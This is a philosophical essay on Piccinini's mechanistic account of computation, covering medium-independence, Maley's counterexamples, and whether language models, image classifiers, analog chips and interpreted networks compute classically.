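Fuentes defends Piccinini's account in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms* and replies that Maley attacks an outdated definition. Piccinini's 2015 book defined medium-independence by sensitivity to certain dimensions of variation, while his 2020 book requires that both the mechanism and the things it processes could be of different physical kinds. A mousetrap fails this test because it has to catch mice, however it is built.

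Fuentes then concedes that the lock computes if its function is described broadly, as opening only for the right pattern. A magnetic card reader does the same thing with a different kind of input and bolt. Considered as a cylinder lock, it doesn't compute, because a device that responded to something other than shape would not be a cylinder lock. Fuentes denies that the sprinkler computes, because its job doesn't depend on the exact speed at which it turns, so relating water pressure to speed is not its function.

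The new definition also helps with another of Maley's examples. Cars contain differential gears, which let the wheels on either side turn at different speeds, and mechanical analog computers used the same gears to do arithmetic. Maley argues that only representation separates the two cases, because in the computer the rotation stands for the value of a variable. But the cases also differ in whether a circuit that adds voltages could replace the gear and the rotating shafts around it. The computer would still do its job with the circuit, but the circuit would not turn a car's wheels.

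The Watt governor is harder to exclude than the sprinkler, because it depends on a fairly exact relation between speed and the position of its arms, and an electronic controller with a sensor and a motorised valve could replace it. Piccinini and Bahar denied that such a governor computes, because a control system can work without converting its signals into an internal medium used only for computing. Brains do convert light and sound into spikes, so this condition would separate them from governors. Maley objects that the condition is not part of the official definition, and suspects that adding it would come close to admitting that computation needs representation. Without it, Piccinini probably has to accept governors and some locks as very simple computers. Accepting them is awkward for an account that is supposed to exclude things that don't compute, but it falls far short of implying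 that everything computes.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini, replying to critics of their 2024 book on the Brains blog, address the other half of the dilemma. They grant that every physical computer depends on its medium, but say the computation is medium-independent because it could also run in something else. Analog integration, for example, can use an electronic amplifier or a ball rolling on a disc. The philosopher Zoe Drayson asked in the comments how this fits with a mechanistic account. Her concern was that abstract vehicles can't be parts of a mechanism, while concrete ones can't be medium-independent. Piccinini answered that an "abstract" vehicle is an aspect of the concrete one that different implementations share. For example, the frequency of a spike train is a real property of a neuron's activity, with real effects, and a chip can have it too.

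This is a good answer, and it means we can discover medium-independence by studying neurons instead of stipulating it. But the lock also qualified under this procedure, so the account still relies on its other conditions to limit what counts as a computer.

In 2025 Piccinini switched to the term "medium flexibility", saying that "medium independence" had caused some confusion. The new term is better because it suggests that a process could run in several media, without implying that it needs no particular properties from them. The change doesn't affect Maley's examples, since a lock that counted as medium-independent also counts as medium-flexible.

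Mazviita Chirimuuta raises an empirical objection. In *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024), a commentary on Anderson and Piccinini's book, she argues that a medium-independent process never makes full use of the system it runs on, because it ignores most of that system's physical properties. Brains are under strict pressure to save energy, so we should expect them to exploit the particular properties of neurons. Anderson and Piccinini reply that an efficient implementation in one medium doesn't prevent the same computation from running less efficiently in another. They are right that efficiency alone doesn't settle the matter. But their own case depends on the claim that frequency and timing are the properties of spikes that matter, and the more of a neuron's chemistry also matters, the fewer other materials could do the same job.

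## Do deep learning systems compute by this criterion?

Deep learning systems are neural networks with many layers of units, whose weights come from training. Nearly all of them run on digital chips, which compute classically because they consist of logic gates. This doesn't show that the networks themselves compute, because a chip also computes classically when it simulates a storm, even though storms don't compute.

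On an ordinary chip, no physical part corresponds to a unit of the network. The memory stores each activation as a number, and the same multiplying circuits process one batch of units after another. Rabiza (2026) points out in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* ("explainable AI") that most deep networks exist only as simulations of this kind. The exceptions run on special hardware with a physical node for each unit. But a simulated network that sorts photographs really does sort them, whereas a simulated storm produces no actual rain.

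Rabiza also quotes the AI researcher Chris Olah's remark that a network's parameters are in some sense a program, which runs on the network's architecture as a virtual machine. This remark and Piccinini's claim that connectionist systems don't execute programs can both be right, though they seem to conflict. The code on the chip multiplies whatever weights it receives, so with new weights it behaves as a different network, much as a universal Turing machine simulates whichever machine it is given a description of. The simulated network can't take new weights in this way, because its weights are built into it, like the table of an ordinary Turing machine.

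### A language model, step by step

A language model takes a piece of text and continues it. The following application of the 2008 criterion to such a model uses Piccinini's definitions but is not his own.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000. Tokens are good candidates for digits because they come in finitely many types and the system never confuses one type with another. They also form strings, since their order matters: "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens but should be continued differently.

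After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network takes a string and scores every token in the vocabulary on how well it fits as the next token. This mapping from strings to scores is a general rule, because it covers every string up to the model's maximum length, and the scores depend on the particular string. Nobody can state the rule briefly, but the weights and the arithmetic specify it completely, without our having to observe the machine's behavior.

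The software still has to use the scores to choose a token. Suppose there are only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. A standard formula turns each score *s* into a probability by dividing e*ˢ* by the sum of these powers over all tokens, which gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same text always gets the same continuation. The whole system then turns strings of digits into strings of digits by a rule, so it computes.

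Usually the software picks at random instead. It draws a number *r* between 0 and 1, and chooses the first token if *r* is below 0.665, the second if *r* is between 0.665 and 0.910, and the third otherwise. If *r* comes from an algorithm, like a laptop's "random" function, a rule still determines the output. If *r* comes from a truly random physical source, the system partly follows a rule and partly operates at random, and Piccinini (2025) treats these as opposites. Arguably, the random source doesn't compute but everything around it does, including the step that compares *r* with the probabilities. An improbable token is not a mistake in the computation, as a noisy unit's failure is, because engineers added the randomness on purpose.

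### Are the steps in between digital?

Whether the model computes classically depends on the processing between tokens. The main objection to treating a large network's hidden values as digits was that noise would make the many types hard to tell apart. This objection does not apply to a digital chip. If the chip stores an activation as 16 binary digits, the activation has at most 2¹⁶, or 65,536, values, which the chip reliably distinguishes. Every multiplication and addition then breaks down into gate operations, much as in the four-bit adder.

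Rabiza accordingly says that deep learning systems perform digital computations on strings of digits, which are ultimately ranges of voltage. Piccinini says nearly the opposite in a footnote to the 2025 paper, which lists four ways in which large language models are "Nonclassical", in the later sense of nondigital:

- They encode information as values along many continuous scales.
- They therefore have to process it with nondigital operations, such as matrix multiplication.
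- They compress statistical patterns in language at many levels, rather than encoding its syntax explicitly.
- They learn by association rather than by testing explicit hypotheses.

The last two points don't bear on whether the computation is digital, because a circuit of logic gates could also store statistics and have its connections set by any learning method. The first two are true of the network as a mathematical object, whose activations can be any real number, but not literally true of a graphics processor, which has no parts for working on continuous values. Piccinini similarly argues in the same paper that a system with no hardware for analog integration can't be a general-purpose analog computer. By that reasoning, a language model on a digital chip only approximates a nondigital network.

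Piccinini could answer that the digital system only approximates a mathematical network, and that this approximation is what matters. Storing activations with 32 binary digits instead of 16 usually changes a model's behaviour very little, so the individual digits explain almost nothing about how it handles language. I think this is right, but it concerns which description explains the most, whereas the 2008 criterion concerns what the mechanism works on. Rabiza is right about the running system, and Piccinini is right about the mathematical network it approximates. Even that network takes tokens as input and produces them as output, which puts it in the grey area between digital and nondigital systems on Piccinini's own spectrum.

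The footnote is part of an argument about brains. Piccinini thinks the success of deep networks supports the claim that neural processing is medium-flexible, since the networks reproduce some of the brain's computational principles in a very different material. Language models also handle human language far better than systems built on explicit symbols, which weakens the case that brains need digital symbols to handle it. The second argument is stronger because it needs only a working counterexample. The first depends on how many of the brain's principles the networks share, and Piccinini grants that there are many differences. Maley's corkscrews are a problem here too, because two devices can do the same job without working on the same properties.

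### Images and analog hardware

An image classifier computes by this criterion if its output is a single label from a fixed list, because its input is a string of digits. Light varies continuously, but the network receives pixel values rather than light. A typical input is a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. That makes a string of 150,528 digits of 256 types. Their arrangement matters, since scrambling the pixels in a picture of a cat makes the cat unrecognisable.

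The verdict changes if we count the camera as part of the system, because the input is then light. The system as a whole does not turn strings into strings, although a large part of it does. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes how a robot's sensors turn physical forces into continuous voltages, which a converter then divides into digital states.

Bishop and Nasuto, who write mainly about consciousness, treat such cases as evidence against mechanistic accounts in general. They argue that what a system computes depends on where an observer draws its boundary, how the observer sorts its states and which mapping the observer uses, and that the physical facts don't settle these choices. They are right that the answer depends on the boundary here, but moving the boundary only changes which system we are asking about. The facts about each system stay the same. The converter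 sorts voltages into types whether or not anyone describes it that way, because the circuits after it respond only to those types. Piccinini also leaves it to engineers and biologists to identify a system's parts and functions, which rules out most arbitrary boundaries but probably not all.

Analog hardware makes a bigger difference. Each weight in a network can be the conductance of a physical component, meaning how easily current flows through it. The current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up. With inputs of 0.2 and 0.5 volts and conductances of 3 and 1 millisiemens, the wire carries 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 milliamperes, which is a weighted sum produced without any digits.

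If such a chip takes continuous signals from a sensor and drives a motor with continuous signals, it doesn't compute in the 2008 sense, though it does in the generic sense. If instead a converter turns tokens into fixed voltages at the input, and a circuit at the output picks the token with the strongest signal, the chip turns strings into strings, but nothing between the input and output is a digit.

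| System | Inputs and outputs | Verdict by the 2008 criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Language model running on a digital chip | Tokens | Computes classically |
| Image classifier on a digital chip, without its camera | Pixel values in, label out | Computes classically |
| The same classifier with its camera | Light in, label out | Does not compute as a whole |
| Analog chip with converters at both ends | Tokens | Computes non-classically |
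| Analog chip between a sensor and a motor | Continuous signals | Does not compute |

The digital chip and the analog chip with converters could have the same weights and output the same tokens, yet they fall into different classes. This is odd for an account that makes computation independent of the medium. It happens because, although both chips map strings to strings in the same way, whether a system counts as classical also depends on whether that mapping breaks down into smaller digital functions, and the hardware can affect that.

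### Taking a trained network apart

We learn little about a language model by breaking it down into gates, because the same gates would do the same jobs with any other weights. People who study trained networks look for larger steps instead. Rabiza argues that they should treat deep networks as mechanisms in Piccinini's sense and explain them as biologists explain organisms, by dividing the system's activity into simpler activities, finding the parts responsible for each, and putting the parts back together to check the explanation.

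One of Rabiza's examples is a study of curve detection by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI. They took an image classifier called InceptionV1, sorted the neurons of its first five convolutional layers into families, and traced the connections between them. They found that detectors for simple local patterns feed into detectors for lines and early curves, which feed into curve detectors. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to copy this arrangement, and its curve detectors behaved much like the originals. The rebuilding makes the study convincing, because a mistaken account of the parts would probably not have produced a working copy.

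Single neurons in language models are harder to interpret because each often responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore broke up a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 "features", each a pattern of activity across many neurons. Some features responded to DNA sequences, others to legal language or Hebrew text. A human judge who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

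One could object that a deep network is only a mathematical specification and has no physical parts to study. Rabiza replies that an explanation can leave out physical details and still be a "mechanism sketch", and that Piccinini already allows mathematically defined mechanisms, such as a Turing machine that nobody has built. This reply supports explaining networks as mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a network computes without hardware, except in the sense that an unbuilt Turing machine does.

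### Computation as causal abstraction

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) offers a more exact test for whether a network carries out particular steps. Under its principle of "no computation without abstraction", a system implements a computation only if the computation is a simplified but causally accurate model of the system, so that intervening on the system has the effects the model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the general mathematics of causal abstraction.

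Their main example is a task from psychology. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in being matched or mismatched. Two diamonds and two smiling faces get a "yes", and so do two mismatched pairs, but one pair of each kind gets a "no". Three XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs are the same, can do this:

*b*₁ = *a*₁ XNOR *a*₂

*b*₂ = *a*₃ XNOR *a*₄

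*c* = *b*₁ XNOR *b*₂

To test whether a network works this way, researchers can run it on a matched first pair and a mismatched second pair, so that it answers "no". They then replace the activations thought to carry *b*₂ with those from a run in which the second pair matched. If the network works like the circuit, its answer should change to "yes". If all such replacements have the predicted effects, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network.

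In a small network built by hand, Geiger and colleagues identify the two units that carry *b*₁. One computes max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and the other max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), so their outputs are equal exactly when the inputs match. In a network that had learned the task, researchers found no such set of units. They found the circuit only after rotating the space of activations, which means describing a layer by directions that combine many units instead of one unit at a time.

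Geiger and colleagues use a second circuit to illustrate a problem with allowing such redescriptions. One gate computes *d*₁, whether the first pair matches. Another computes *d*₂, the whole answer, directly from all four inputs, and the output copies *d*₂. No part compares the second pair. But *d*₁ XNOR *d*₂ always gives the right value for *b*₂, whether the second pair matches, so after redescription the circuit counts as going through the original three steps. For the inputs 1, 1, 1, 0, for instance, *d*₁ is 1 and *d*₂ is 0, so *d*₁ XNOR *d*₂ is 0, which correctly indicates that the second pair is mismatched.

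*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) shows that if any redescription is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, provided the network is large enough and its layers lose almost no information. This is a modern version of Putnam and Searle's argument, and Piccinini's reply to them works here too. In the second circuit, *d*₁ has no effect on the output and no part has the function of comparing the second pair, so on the mechanistic account the circuit doesn't perform that step.

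Geiger and colleagues are more permissive. When the aim is to explain one fixed behaviour, they are inclined to accept any causal abstraction as an implementation, because it tells us how to control the system. They ask for more when the aim is to predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child really compares each pair, we can expect the child to cope when arrows replace the faces. An artificial redescription gives us no reason to expect this, which is one motive for allowing only linear redescriptions, such as rotations. This limit is also imperfect, because small recurrent networks sometimes store information in nonlinear ways.

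### Would interpretable steps make a network classical?

Finding steps inside a network could show that it was misclassified as non-classical, but only if the steps are digital and parts of the network perform them.

The network that learned the matching task would meet the first condition if its activations along the rotated directions fall into two well-separated groups and later layers respond only to which group an activation is in. In that case, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are digits. The second condition is harder to meet, because Piccinini requires parts in space and time, and a direction across many units is not a part in the way a gate is. Each unit may contribute to both variables at once. I would still count this network as classical, because its intermediate values play the same role as the signals between gates in the three-gate circuit, but a stricter reading of "part" would exclude it.

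The curve detectors, by contrast, are clearly parts into which the classifier's activity breaks down, but their activations are graded, and a strong response has a different effect from a weak one. The same is true of the features in language models. These discoveries explain the networks step by step, but they don't show that the steps are digital computations. They do undermine the idea that a nonclassical network must work only as a whole. The 2008 classification has no separate place for a network that breaks down cleanly into nondigital steps.
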